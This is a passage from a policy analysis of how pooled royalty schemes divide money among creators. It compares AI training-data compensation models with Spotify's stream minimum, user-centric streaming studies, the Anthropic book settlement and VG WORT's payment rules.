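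The model also treats creators as one group and has no rule for dividing the money among them, so a hundred publishers could receive the whole $32.2 billion without changing any other figure. A small rights holder could easily prefer the statutory licence even though it pays creators far less in total. If the million holders in the worked example shared $2.2 billion by number of works, the median holder, with two works, would receive about $300. In a licensing market, that holder would get nothing unless a developer thought two works were worth negotiating for.

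The model also cannot be used to judge whether a minimum is worthwhile, because it leaves out the fixed cost per payment that could justify one. It sets the cost of running the pool at 10% of the money, roughly the average in the accounts that Peukert collected from European collecting bodies. At that rate, delivering a $14 payment costs $1.40, and delivering the largest holder's $6.9 million costs $690,000.

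The royalty in Peukert's pool exists to pay for new works. By that standard, a minimum threshold would do harm only if the people it excluded would create less without the money. Peukert advises regulators to err on the side of a higher royalty, because a slight overpayment does little harm while an underpayment reduces the supply of new works.

### Creators who become data suppliers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models two individual creators, one of whom makes better work than the other. Both sell through a platform that also sells the output of an AI trained on their work, an arrangement similar to Shutterstock's. Customers can buy from a creator whose style is close to what they want, or pay for AI output that matches their taste exactly. A creator who cannot cover their costs leaves and withdraws their training data.

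When the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep human work cheap enough to sell, because if the weaker creator's sales fell too far, that creator would leave and the AI would get worse. When the platform has to share its AI revenue, that income can cover the creator's costs instead. The platform no longer needs to protect the creator's sales, so it raises the price of human work and customers switch to AI.

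In one of the paper's examples, when creators get no share of AI revenue, the weaker creator serves about 5% of customers, the better creator 35%, and the AI 60%. When the two creators split 30% of AI revenue equally, the weaker creator sells nothing, the better creator serves 7.5%, and the AI serves 92.5%. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases. The weaker creator's income before costs still rises about fifteenfold because of this share. Customers are worse off with compensation because human work costs more and the platform charges them the full amount that AI output is worth to them.

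Compensation in this model therefore protects creators' incomes but not their audience. That might suit an illustrator who mainly wants to pay the rent, but not one who wants people to buy and display the pictures. The effect weakens if the AI is hard to steer, because customers who struggle with prompts go back to buying from people.

Whether the weaker creator can stay depends on how the platform divides the money between the creators. Luo and colleagues find that an equal split is enough to keep the weaker creator in, even when that creator's data adds almost nothing to the AI's quality, provided the other creator's work is sufficiently better. If the platform instead pays each creator in proportion to their contribution to quality, the weaker creator can cover their costs only if they contribute enough. In the example, they need at least about 6% of the creators' money.

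The equal split works partly because the weaker creator's data also helps the AI serve customers who like that creator's style. Without that data, the AI would attract no customers at the prices the platform charges. The quality measure doesn't count this benefit. A real pool could have the same flaw if its key rewarded works for improving a model's average performance, regardless of whether they were the only examples of something.

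With only two creators, however, an equal split gives each half the money, and losing either one seriously damages the AI. In a pool with a million members, an equal share of $100 million is $100, and a developer would barely notice one departure. Luo and colleagues also assume that creators who leave take their data with them. They acknowledge that this fits renewable licences and new work better than old work to which the platform keeps permanent rights. The weaker creator in their model makes lower-quality work, so it doesn't represent someone who owns a small number of good works.

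### The case for paying only some creators

A pool could deliberately pay some people nothing to spend more on work that would not otherwise exist. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies a platform where each creator either makes a work by hand, at a cost, or generates one with AI for free. The platform can't tell the two apart. AI output doesn't match the spread of customers' tastes, so some niches have too few works. To encourage handmade work, the platform pays a flat bonus only for works whose revenue reaches a threshold. The threshold saves money on creators who would use AI anyway and keeps the platform from rewarding spam.

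In a simulation, a platform that paid no bonus made a profit of 0.781 per customer, in the model's units. Paying a bonus of 0.150 for works that earned at least 0.110 raised the profit to 0.806. Lowering the threshold to 0.105 increased revenue further, but by less than the cost of the extra bonuses, so profit fell to 0.789.

The more inclusive threshold did slightly better over a longer period. Chaimanowong ran the market for ten rounds, training each round's AI on the works from the round before. Total profit was 7.60 with no bonus, 8.16 with the threshold at 0.110 and 8.19 with it at 0.105. Without a bonus, the AI's output drifted towards a middle ground that few customers wanted. Paying more creators kept the training data closer to people's tastes, and a single round captures only part of this benefit. But an even lower threshold with a larger bonus reduced the total to 7.76.

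This threshold disadvantages niches less than Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams does, because revenue per work in the model depends on the number of customers per work. A niche with 1,000 customers and 10 works has 100 customers per work, while a mainstream genre with a million customers and 100,000 works has 10. Each niche work therefore earns more and is more likely to qualify.

That holds only if customers can find the niche works and spread their attention evenly among them, as Chaimanowong assumes. In a market where a few works in every genre take most of the revenue, the same threshold would exclude most niche creators. Each creator in the model also makes at most one work, so the model can't be used to compare small holders with large ones. The aim is to maximise the platform's profit, and in one example where the AI already matches customers' tastes fairly well, the best policy for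 that aim is to pay no bonus.

In *Compensation Design*, Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026) study the more general problem of dividing a fixed budget among contributors who can opt out and whose costs are private. They prove that paying people by marginal contribution, the value the collection would lose without them, always produces at least one stable outcome, in which nobody would gain by changing their decision to join or stay out. If each person's costs are small compared with the budget, the resulting collection is worth at least about half as much as the best one the budget could buy. No rule that ignores costs and avoids random choices can guarantee more than half. Payment by Shapley value, which averages a contributor's added value over every possible order of joining, may have no stable outcome.

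These guarantees hold only if the payer knows how much each contributor adds and an addition is worth less when the collection is already larger. Under those conditions, the rule excludes people whose work duplicates someone else's.

Suppose a developer has $100 to spend on three photographers, each of whom spends $5 to take part. Two have nearly identical pictures of the same bridge, and the third has the only pictures of a village festival, which are as valuable as pictures of the bridge. When all three take part, the developer would lose nothing if one bridge photographer left, so both bridge photographers earn $0 and the festival photographer earns $50. One bridge photographer then drops out, and the other becomes the only source of bridge pictures and also earns $50.

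An equal split would have paid each of the three about $33 and kept them all, but the collection would still have covered only the bridge and the festival. In this case, excluding a small contributor doesn't reduce the range of subjects available to the developer. But if the developer had set a minimum number of pictures and the festival photographer had fallen below it, the collection would have lost one of its two subjects.

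## What music streaming payouts show

Music streaming services run the largest pro-rata pools in operation. Spotify paid out more than $10 billion from its pool in 2024 and added a usage minimum in April of that year. Payout data from these services can test some of the economic models' predictions. The data suggest that Spotify's minimum stopped payment for most tracks but redistributed very little money, and that a different formula for dividing the pool would redistribute much more.

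### Spotify's minimum

A track on Spotify earns recording royalties only if it has had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that cheats can't aim for it, according to its *Track monetization eligibility*. Some promotional sites report that the minimum has risen to 10,000 streams, but the minimum in Spotify's own rules was still 1,000 in July 2026.

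Spotify checks each track every month. A track that qualifies earns for all of that month's streams but never for earlier ones. In Spotify's example, a track gets 750 streams in its first month and 500 in its second, and earns only on the 500, so 60% of its streams over the two months never earn anything. The track can also lose its eligibility later if its streams fall.

Each recording has to qualify separately. A live version and a studio version count as two recordings, but the single and album copies of the same recording usually count as one. The rule doesn't affect royalties for songwriters and music publishers.

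Spotify makes no money from the change. It gives the money that excluded tracks would have earned to the qualifying tracks in proportion to their streams, so each of those earns about 0.5% more.

### Most tracks but little money

The most detailed outside estimate, from Tony van Veen in *Spotify Responds*, puts the royalties withheld under the rule in 2024 at $46.9 million. Van Veen runs Disc Makers, a company that makes CDs and vinyl records for independent musicians.

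The estimate uses figures from the data company Luminate, which counted 202.2 million tracks. About 175.5 million of them, or 87%, had fewer than 1,000 streams. Luminate reported the number of tracks in each band of stream counts but not their average streams, so van Veen assumed the averages and multiplied by a royalty of 0.33 cents per stream.

| Streams in 2024 | Tracks | Assumed average streams | Royalties withheld | Per track |
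|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 93.2 million | 2 | $0.6 million | under 1 cent |
| 11–100 | 47.7 million | 40 | $6.3 million | 13 cents |
| 101–999 | 34.6 million | 350 | $40 million | $1.16 |

The top band accounts for 85% of the total, so the estimate depends mainly on the assumed average of 350 streams. With an average of 250, the total would be about $35 million, and with 450 it would be about $58 million.

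Spotify's figures lead to a similar amount. When it announced the rule in 2023, it said that tracks below the minimum accounted for 0.5% of streams. In *Rethinking Royalties*, a collection of comments from CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, Joost Poort of the University of Amsterdam estimated that those streams were worth around $40 million a year. Spotify repeated the 0.5% in its reply to van Veen and added that the pool had passed $10 billion, which would make the amount $50 million. But if that pool includes songwriters' royalties, the rule applies only to the recordings' share. According to FMQ's *slicing and dicing the streaming revenue cake*, recordings receive 55–60% of a service's revenue and songs 10–15%, so leaving out the songwriters' share would lower the figure to about $40 million.

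The number of excluded tracks is less certain. Spotify's *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* (2024) refers to tens of millions of tracks that earn about $0.02 a month each. Even 99 million such tracks would earn less than $24 million a year. Reaching $40 million would take about 167 million tracks, or 111 million at the $0.03 a month that Spotify gives elsewhere. Spotify's payment figures therefore imply more than "tens of millions" of excluded tracks, and perhaps nearly as many as van Veen counts.

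Van Veen's count is also flawed because it treats Luminate's figures as if they described Spotify alone. Spotify replied that more than 1,000 songs on its service have passed a billion streams, while van Veen counted 33. Spotify appears to be counting lifetime streams and van Veen counted those from a single year, so the two figures may not be comparable.

Spotify's rule resembles the most unequal case in the earlier worked example because it excludes perhaps 87% of tracks but redistributes only about 0.5% of the money.

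### Which musicians gain and lose

A single track can lose at most 999 streams' worth of royalties, or about $3.30 a year, so a musician's loss depends on how many tracks they have below the threshold. In *Spotify's Royalty Threshold Is Conscious Parallelism Reshaping the Music Business*, Castle (2025) objects that Spotify judges each track alone and ignores the artist's total. A musician with one song that gets 9,000 streams a year would earn about $30, while a musician with the same total from ten songs with 900 streams each would earn nothing.

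Large record companies also own many recordings that few people play. An owner gains only if tracks below the minimum supply less than about 0.5% of its streams. A label that gets 5% of its streams from such tracks loses about 4.5% of its income, while a star with none gains 0.5%. The rule therefore favours owners whose streams come mostly from popular tracks. Many of them are large, but a musician whose only song is a hit also benefits.

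Spotify divides the redistributed money in proportion to streams. Martin Kretschmer, another contributor to the CREATe collection, cites data in which the top 0.4% of artists accounted for 60% of streams. If that holds for Spotify, those artists would receive about $24 million of the $40 million. A musician whose qualifying tracks earn $1,000 a year would receive an extra $5.

Spotify said its 2024 royalty policies would direct an extra $1 billion to "emerging and professional artists" over five years. The minimum threshold would supply $40 million a year, or a fifth of that total. According to Hits Daily Double's *SPOTIFY LOCKS IN NEW ROYALTY RULES*, the policies also charge labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant fake streaming and require noise recordings, such as rain, to last at least two minutes before they earn anything.

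Spotify defends the minimum mainly by arguing that small payments often never reached musicians. Independent musicians usually get their royalties through a distributor, a company that delivers their tracks to streaming services. Distributors typically won't pay out a balance until it reaches a set amount, between $2 and $50, and withdrawing the money costs $1 to $20. A song earning 2 cents a month would take more than eight years to reach even $2.

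That is a good argument about a musician with one obscure song, but distributors add up the earnings from a musician's whole catalogue, as a commenter on van Veen's article pointed out. Thirty songs with 900 streams each would earn about $89 a year, enough to pass a $50 minimum. Under Spotify's rule the musician gets none of that money, whereas a distributor's minimum mostly delays payments.

Poort accepts the trade-off because the cost of processing tiny payments reduces what is left for rights holders overall. Ula Furgal, a copyright lecturer at Glasgow, replies in the same collection that EU law requires pay in proportion to the use of a work, and that paying nothing is hard to reconcile with this. That objection applies however small the sum is. Arthur Ehlinger, who edited the collection, asks what would stop Spotify from raising the minimum to 10,000 or 100,000 streams.

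### Higher and softer minimums

The music strategist Joel Gouveia wants a much higher minimum, with Spotify paying only artists who have at least 250,000 monthly listeners, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As Spotify lowers monetization threshold for podcasters, should it increase payout barrier*. Gouveia argues that artists below that level get at most $100 a month, too little to sustain a career, and that paying them dilutes the income of artists with real audiences.

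Gouveia estimates that the average payment would rise from about 0.4 cents per stream to between 0.65 and 0.8 cents. An artist with a million streams a month would earn $6,500–8,000 instead of $4,000. If the pool stays the same size, rates could rise that far only if the excluded artists now receive 38–50% of it. The proposal would therefore take roughly $4–5 billion a year from smaller artists, about a hundred times as much as the present 1,000-stream minimum does.

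Deezer, a French service, reduces small artists' payments without eliminating them. Under the "artist-centric" system it introduced with Universal Music Group in 2023, a stream counts double if the artist has more than 500 monthly listeners and 1,000 monthly plays. If artists who meet those conditions have 95% of all streams, doubling their weight leaves the others with 2.6% of the pool instead of 5%. The smaller artists' pay falls by nearly half, while qualifying artists' pay rises by 2.6%. Because Deezer counts an artist's plays across all their tracks, a musician with ten little-played songs may qualify even if each song would fall below Spotify's threshold.

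Believe, which owns the distributor TuneCore, criticised Deezer's system for taking money from rising artists and giving it to established ones. But Believe's chief executive welcomed Spotify's 2024 package, so independent music companies haven't treated all minimums alike.

The gains to professional artists appear to be small. *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market* (Moreau, Wikström and colleagues, 2024) simulated an artist-centric system using 890 million streams from 154,505 users of a leading French service, and found that it would not significantly improve professional artists' pay, although it was designed to do so. *Expectation Meets Reality* (Jensen and Wikström, 2025), which studied about 160,000 users of a French platform, reported that recent changes by two platforms had shifted very little revenue. Low minimums can't raise pay much for the artists above them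 because the artists below them earned so little.

### What a different key would do

Researchers have also compared pro-rata payouts with what rights holders would receive for the same listening under user-centric division. *Pro Rata and User Centric Distribution Models* (Muikku, 2017) was the earliest comparison to use Spotify's data. Four Finnish organisations representing music publishers, musicians, composers and lyricists commissioned it. They had an interest in the result, and one of the study's starting hypotheses was that pro-rata favours a few top rights holders.

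Spotify supplied data on every stream by its paying subscribers in Finland during March 2016, more than eight million in all. A researcher at Aalto University took a random sample of 10,000 tracks, which covered 4,493 artists. The top 0.4% of artists, about 18, received 9.9% of the money under pro-rata division but 5.6% under user-centric division. None of the 18 gained from the change. Among the other artists, gains or losses of 50% or more were not rare.

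The sample makes those individual changes look larger than they would be over a full month's listening. It contained 22,496 streams by 8,051 subscribers, or about 2.8 each, and the calculation divided each subscriber's whole monthly contribution of about €7 among those few streams. Someone who played 300 tracks might appear in the sample with only one, and that track would receive the full €7. A second run with 50,000 tracks gave the same overall pattern, but the 4.3-point fall for the top artists is still a rough figure.

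Moreau and colleagues had nearly 5,800 streams per user, so their data didn't have this problem. They also found that user-centric division would take money from superstars, rap and hip-hop, and new releases, and that it would move more money than the artist-centric system would.

Academic marketing researchers reached a similar conclusion about genres from a survey of 3,326 people in Germany in early 2019. They asked what people listened to, for how long and how much they paid, and combined the answers with song lengths from Spotify. Scaling the results up to Spotify's worldwide payments, they estimated that user-centric division would have moved nearly €170 million a year between genres. Hip-hop and rap would have lost about €109 million and electronic dance music €37 million. Rock would have gained €66 million, metal €36 million and classical music €30 million.

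Fans of German rap listen for longer than average and the songs are short, so each fan produces many streams for one monthly fee. The economic models predict this pattern. But the survey relied on people's estimates of their own listening, and it measured genres rather than individual artists. An unknown rapper would probably lose money under user-centric division, while a famous rock band could gain.

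These studies all calculated what a service would have paid. SoundCloud introduced user-centric division in 2021, under the name Fan-Powered Royalties, and asked the research firm MIDiA to evaluate it. *Building a fan economy with Fan-Powered Royalties* (Cirisano, Gresham and Thakrar, 2022) compared payments to 118,000 artists over 11 months with what pro-rata would have paid them. It found that 56% of the artists earned more under the new system, as did 63% of those with between 100 and 100,000 listeners.

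MIDiA Research's *Changing streaming’s royalty model will unlock a new music economy* (2022) found that 10.2% more artists earned between $100 and $1,000 than would have under pro-rata, but only 1.9% more earned over $10,000. The artists who gained relied heavily on a few devoted listeners, with 42% of their income coming from the 1.9% of their audience who contributed more than 10 cents a month.

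Even so, 46% of the artists earned less than $1. User-centric division can double such a payment and still leave it too small to justify a bank transfer. Cirisano and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of an income minimum within the new system, and ask whether most artists should get extra cents if that means fewer extra dollars for those close to making a living.

SoundCloud may not be typical. Its listeners can message artists and comment on songs, which helps musicians build a loyal following. Only independent artists could join the scheme, so a comparison among them can't show how much money would move from major-label stars to everyone else.

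The German musicians' association Pro Musik published another analysis of SoundCloud data, described in Nialler9's *new report says user centric streaming models may not be fairer*. It estimated that user-centric division would move more than 25% of streaming revenue between artist profiles, or €161 million a year in Germany alone. Income would change by at least 40% for about 68% of profiles. Almost a third of profiles would gain that much, so about another third would lose that much, including many small artists, since most artists are small.

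The estimates vary widely, but all the measured shifts are much larger than the one from Spotify's minimum. The Finnish top artists' loss equals 4.3% of the pool, nearly nine times the 0.5% that the minimum redistributes. The choice of allocation key therefore affects how much top artists receive more than the minimum does, although the minimum determines whether most tracks earn anything.

### Fraud and AI-made tracks

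Preventing fraud is a better reason for a minimum than raising professionals' income. Spotify says its rule discourages schemes in which people upload hundreds or thousands of recordings to earn a little on each. At van Veen's rate, a fraudster with 10,000 tracks and 900 fake streams on each would have made about $30,000 a year before the rule and would make nothing under it.

But the cheat could delete 1,000 of the tracks and spread the same nine million streams over the rest, giving each exactly 1,000, enough to pass the stream minimum. This is why Spotify also requires enough different listeners, which forces the cheat to run more accounts. The listener rule can also deny payment to honest musicians. A choir whose 20 most loyal fans play a recording 60 times each would reach 1,200 streams and might still earn nothing.

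SoundCloud's figures support the prediction that user-centric division deters this kind of fraud without a minimum threshold. Artists who lost more than 75% of their income in the change averaged 914 streams per fan, compared with 13 for everyone else. One artist had 3,873 streams per fan, and their payout fell from $8,400 under pro-rata to $24. Cirisano and colleagues suspected bots, partly because some of that artist's songs had tens of thousands of plays and others fewer than 100. They couldn't yet tell how fraudsters would adapt to the new system.

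Some fake streaming isn't meant to earn royalties, so a payment minimum does little to deter it. Cirisano and colleagues mention a farm (a room of devices playing music nonstop) that charged $1,500 for 100,000 streams. Those streams would earn about $330 at van Veen's rate, so a buyer would lose money unless the higher play count brought some other benefit, such as a place in Spotify's recommendations.

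AI has made it much cheaper to upload music in bulk. YouTube responded on 4 December 2026 by excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its subscription payouts, as announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). These tracks can still earn advertising money, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription royalties. *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube identifies the excluded tracks with its own detection technology, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks.

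YouTube hasn't shown how much money was at stake. Waleed Diab, its head of recorded music business development, told the Financial Times that a huge influx of low-effort music was taking money from human artists. But he declined to say how much AI music the service holds and said the financial effect on artists had not been significant so far. Music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make the change and have pressed Spotify to do the same.

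For a small musician, YouTube's rule is safer than a minimum number of streams, because a human recording with a dozen plays still qualifies. The main danger is that a human recording could be misidentified as AI, which would cost the artist their subscription income. Spotify's minimum excludes rarely played songs, whether human or AI, but a popular AI song still earns money. Under YouTube's rule, even a popular AI song earns no subscription money.

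### Whether musicians release different music

There is no evidence so far that Spotify's minimum has changed what musicians release. Moreau and colleagues held listening and releases fixed in their simulations. On SoundCloud, artists mostly carried on as usual during the period MIDiA studied.

The amounts suggest that the effect would be small, since a musician who loses at most $3.30 a year on a track has little financial reason to withdraw it. Van Veen, who opposes the rule, advises musicians to stay on Spotify because leaving isn't realistic and new fans may discover them there. Most of the excluded tracks remain available and go unpaid. Castle adds that Spotify still benefits from them because they fill playlists and supply data for its recommendations.

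Payment rules may still influence music over a longer period. Pro-rata pools pay the same for a short song as for a long one, which rewards artists for making shorter songs. The German survey paper reports that average song length fell by about 10% in five years, or 2.5 seconds a year. It offers the payment rule as a possible explanation but does not test it.

### From streams to training data

These comparisons depend on a count of each listener's plays, and training has no equivalent. A developer can record how many times it used each file, but that number reflects the developer's choices, not how many people wanted the work. If a developer used every file the same number of times, a pool divided by that count would pay the same for a bestselling novel as for an unread one, and a minimum of 1,000 uses would exclude either every work or none.

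Retrieval is closer to streaming because developers can log it. A pool could require a page to be retrieved 1,000 times a year before it earned anything. If retrievals are as concentrated on popular pages as streams are on popular songs, this threshold would exclude most pages and redistribute little money. The pool would also attract the same kinds of fraud as streaming, since site owners could pay for automated questions that lead to their own pages.

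Payout minimums carry over more directly to AI training, because a bank transfer costs the same whether it pays for songs or data. Distributors' experience suggests applying the minimum to an owner's whole balance and carrying unpaid amounts forward, so that thirty small works can together earn a payment.

A pool for training could also use outside measures of popularity, such as web traffic, as one option in the Indian plan would. But a model can still learn something from a text that few people read, whereas a song that nobody plays in a given month gives a streaming service's customers nothing that month. A grammar of a minority language might have only a dozen readers and fall below any popularity minimum, even if it were the model's main source on that language.

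## What copyright settlements and collecting societies show

Funds that pay many authors, journalists or songwriters from a shared pool are much older than generative AI, and few divide the money strictly by use. Several pay the same sum for every qualifying work or cap what one claimant can receive. Small claimants who qualify do better under these rules than under proportional division. Many works do not qualify for payment from the two funds with the best records, a $1.5 billion book settlement and a German fund for online texts.

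### Who could join the Anthropic settlement

Anthropic settled over its downloads from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The libraries held about seven million works, according to *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) by Writer Beware, a watchdog site for authors. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July 2026 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

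The settlement resolves claims over past downloading and copying and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. Anthropic told the court that it had trained none of its commercially released language models on either library. The settlement is therefore better evidence of what it takes to find and pay the owners of half a million books than of what training data is worth.

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the seven million. The excluded share would be somewhat lower if the seven million includes duplicate copies. Writer Beware reports that foreign and unregistered works made up the vast majority of the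 pirated material.

The registration rule follows from American law. Timely registration lets an owner seek statutory damages, which range from $200 to $150,000 per work and require no proof of loss. It also serves as evidence of ownership, so the court didn't have to examine half a million separate ownership histories. Large American publishers routinely register their books, but a self-published novelist may never have heard of registration, and a publisher in Milan doesn't need to register to own copyright in Italy.

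Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among those who objected. The judge rejected requests to widen the list, partly because people outside a settlement have no standing to object to it. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. Garzanti is not a small publisher, so the rule depended more directly on owners' country and paperwork than on their size.

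Excluded owners can still sue Anthropic, but without timely registration they generally can't get statutory damages and would have to prove their losses or Anthropic's profits from the piracy. For a novel that sells forty copies a year, the provable loss might not cover the court's filing fee.

### An equal payment for every book

The settlement pays the same amount for each listed work, whether it is a bestseller or a monograph that went out of print in 1994. The court's figures give the following division, before interest:

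| Use of the money | Total | Per listed work |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million | $211 |
| Lawyers' past expenses | $2.6 million | $5 |
| Reserve for administration and other future costs | $18.2 million | $38 |
| Awards to three lead plaintiffs | $45,000 | 9 cents |
| Left for owners | $1,377.5 million | $2,855 |

A publisher with 10,000 listed books gets far more than an author with one, but both are paid the same rate per book. A minimum payment rule is unnecessary when the smallest claim is worth thousands of dollars. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million in fees, and the judge's reduction of that request gave owners about $178 more per work.

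Authors and publishers then divide each book's share. For trade books, they can choose the default equal split or follow their contract. For educational works, the contract always sets the split. An author on the default split would get about $1,430, and a self-published author who owns all the rights would keep the whole $2,855. A court-appointed official settles disputes. Two objectors feared that this official would favour publishers, but the judge had checked for conflicts of interest and overruled them.

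By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, up from about 55% in mid-March, so many claims arrived late. The rate counts works, not people, so it doesn't show how many individual authors took part or whether small owners were more likely to miss out.

To find the owners, the administrator gathered addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and book databases, then sent notices to nearly 595,000 possible claimants. It followed up with reminders and a social media campaign. Even so, an author in Mexico told the court that she couldn't understand the notice and that nobody had provided a Spanish translation. The judge let her leave the settlement after the deadline.

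The administrator's expected bill is about $15 million, or $31 per listed work. That is about 1% of this fund, but the same cost per work would use up a small levy. In the Books3 example from Pasquale and Sun, a $5 million levy would pay about $25 per book, less than the $31 this settlement is expected to spend on finding and paying each book's owners.

Nearly 42,000 works remained unclaimed in April. The parties expect to share any leftover money among the claimants, unless the sums are too small to be worth sending. If only the claimed works were paid, the amount per work would rise from about $2,855 to $3,127. Any money still left would go to a charitable or similar purpose with the court's approval, and none would return to Anthropic.

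### VG WORT's minimum number of visits

VG WORT, the German collecting society for writers and publishers, runs a scheme closer to the proposed AI levies. Most of its income comes from payments that German law requires on copiers, printers, computers and phones in return for allowing private copying. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, shows income of €150.6 million and payments to about 142,500 recipients, including people who publish on the web.

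A writer or publisher who wants to claim for an online text inserts a small digital marker that counts visits. Only visits from Germany qualify. The text must normally have at least 1,800 characters, and it must reach a minimum number of visits each calendar year. That minimum was 1,500 according to VG WORT's *Information zur geplanten METIS Reform* (2025). Writers usually learn the exact number only around the end of the year, according to VG WORT's *Teilnahmebedingungen T.O.M* (2026). The count restarts each January, so a text with 1,400 visits every year never earns anything.

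VG WORT counted 37.4 billion visits to 38.9 million marked texts in 2025, an average of 961 per text, so more than a third of the texts must have had fewer than 1,500 visits. The share is probably much larger, since a few popular articles can account for millions of visits. An article in Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany with at most a few tens of thousands of speakers, would have to attract an improbably large part of its possible readership to reach 1,500 visits.

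The money stays in the fund and raises the payment for texts that qualify. In 2025 the online fund paid €39.3 million to 47,713 authors, an average of €823 each, and €9.9 million to 368 publishers, an average of about €26,800 each.

Above the minimum, popularity has little effect on payment. Under VG WORT's *Verteilungsplan* (2026), which sets the rules for payouts from 2028, every qualifying text earns the same basic sum. A text with 15 times the minimum number of visits earns 20% more, and one with 150 times the minimum earns 40% more. With the minimum at 1,500 visits, an article with 225,000 would earn 1.4 times as much as one with 1,500, whereas pro-rata division would pay it 150 times as much. The minimum itself matters much more, because a text that misses it by one visit earns nothing.

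VG WORT's rule differs from Spotify's threshold, above which tracks still earn by the stream. The VG WORT rule takes money from the least-read texts, but it also takes a great deal from the most-read ones and gives it to texts with a few thousand visits. A specialist journalist with a modest following could benefit greatly.

### Other ways to qualify

VG WORT changed its rules because its 2023 study of what people copy from the internet found that its payments, which depend on visit counts, gave too little weight to certain kinds of text. Under the new plan, a text of more than 10,000 characters in a publication with a standard identifier, such as an ISBN, needs only 375 visits, a quarter of the usual minimum. Visits to texts behind a paywall count three times, and poems of any length can qualify.

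The plan also reserves up to 20% of the online money for works that can show circulation in another way. For example, an e-book can qualify with 50 recorded sales, and a journal article can qualify if at least two research libraries provide access to the journal. Each work gets a single payment instead of a yearly one. A personal blog with 800 visits per post, no identifier and no library listing gets nothing by either route.

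The minimum for printed scholarly books is easier to meet. A book earns the full rate if library catalogues list it at five or more locations across at least two regional networks, and it can earn half with only three locations. In 2025 the full payment to authors was €1,818, made once per book and adjusted for length. Even a minority-language grammar with a dozen readers could earn this sum if five research libraries had bought it. The rule relies on librarians' decisions to buy a book instead of its popularity. Those decisions seem a better guide to a text's value for training than traffic does, though nobody has tested them for that purpose.

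VG WORT pays for online texts only if search engines can find them and they carry no copy protection. A similar rule in an AI fund would affect what models can learn, because it would give owners a reason to leave their work open to crawlers, unless they expected to miss the minimum. VG WORT says it can't predict how its new rules will change what people submit, and it plans to report on their effects in 2029.

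VG WORT also helps some writers according to need through its social fund, which granted about €0.6 million to 134 applicants in 2025, an average of roughly €4,500 each. That total is tiny compared with the main payouts, but few of those writers could have received as much as their grant from a slightly larger share of the online fund.

### What a cap on large claimants does

VG WORT's new plan limits each author to 0.1% of the authors' online money and each publisher to 10% of the publishers' money. At 2025 levels, those caps would be about €39,000 and €987,000. Any money above the caps goes into the next year's distribution.

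A cap can move more money than a minimum. In the earlier example, a million owners share $100 million and the largest receives $6.9 million. A cap of 0.1% of the pool would limit the 97 largest owners to $100,000 each and move about $26 million to everyone else, raising their payments by about 41%. The $50 minimum moved $13.7 million from smaller owners to larger ones.

The median owner, who has two works, would still get less than $20, up from $14. More than 800,000 owners would still be owed less than $50. Most of the redistributed money would go to mid-sized and fairly large owners, because they own most of the remaining works.

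Under Britain's Public Lending Right, the government pays authors for each loan of their books from public libraries. The scheme has long had a minimum payment of £1 a year and a cap of £6,600. At a rate of 12 pence per loan, an author would reach the minimum with nine loans and the cap with 55,000. Money that the cap withholds from bestselling authors raises the rate for the rest. The minimum excludes only people with almost no recorded loans, who each lose less than £1 a year.

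Canada has capped payments to categories of claimants rather than to individual claimants. Under a deal linked to the Online News Act of 2023, Google agreed to pay Canadian news organisations C$100 million a year, rising with inflation. The money is shared in proportion to the number of full-time-equivalent journalists each organisation employs, but private broadcasters can receive at most 30% of the total and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, at most 7%. If broadcasters employed half of all the journalists, these caps would reduce their payment per journalist by 26% and raise everyone else's by 26%.

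Counting journalists means a weekly paper with four reporters gets four shares whether it has 2,000 readers or 200,000. This keeps a local paper's share from shrinking because national papers have more traffic. But news businesses generally need at least two journalists to qualify, so a reporter who runs a town's only news site alone would normally get nothing. The caps on broadcasters don't help that reporter, and they benefit national newspaper chains as well as independent weeklies.

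Caps are easiest to enforce where large owners can't leave. German law lets only collecting societies claim the device levy, so a big publisher that dislikes VG WORT's cap can't collect the money by itself, but it could leave a voluntary AI pool. A large owner might also divide its claims among several subsidiaries to get around a cap, so the rules would have to treat companies with the same owner as one claimant.

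### How sampling misses rare works

Many collecting societies can't record every use, so they survey a selection of libraries, radio stations or venues and estimate the rest. The Public Lending Right, for example, has traditionally used loans from a sample of library authorities to estimate loans across the country.

Suppose a survey records 1% of all loans at random. The chance that it misses a book altogether is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of loans:

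| Loans per year | Chance that the survey misses the book |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

A society usually corrects for this by counting each recorded loan as 100. Over many years, the author with ten loans a year would receive about the right total, but in any one year would most likely receive nothing and would occasionally be paid for 100 loans. An author with a hundred little-borrowed books would have a steadier income, because the lucky and unlucky results would largely cancel out. Sampling therefore leaves small owners with more risk even when it is fair on average.

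Real loans also cluster. People borrow a history of one fishing village mostly in and around that village, so its author's payment depends on whether the nearest libraries are in the sample. If the same libraries stay in the sample for years, the errors no longer cancel out.

VG WORT reduces the problem for some books with a flat payment. It pays the same sum to every author whose non-fiction or scholarly books appear in its surveys of public library loans, however many books or loans the survey found. Authors whose books don't appear get nothing from this payment.

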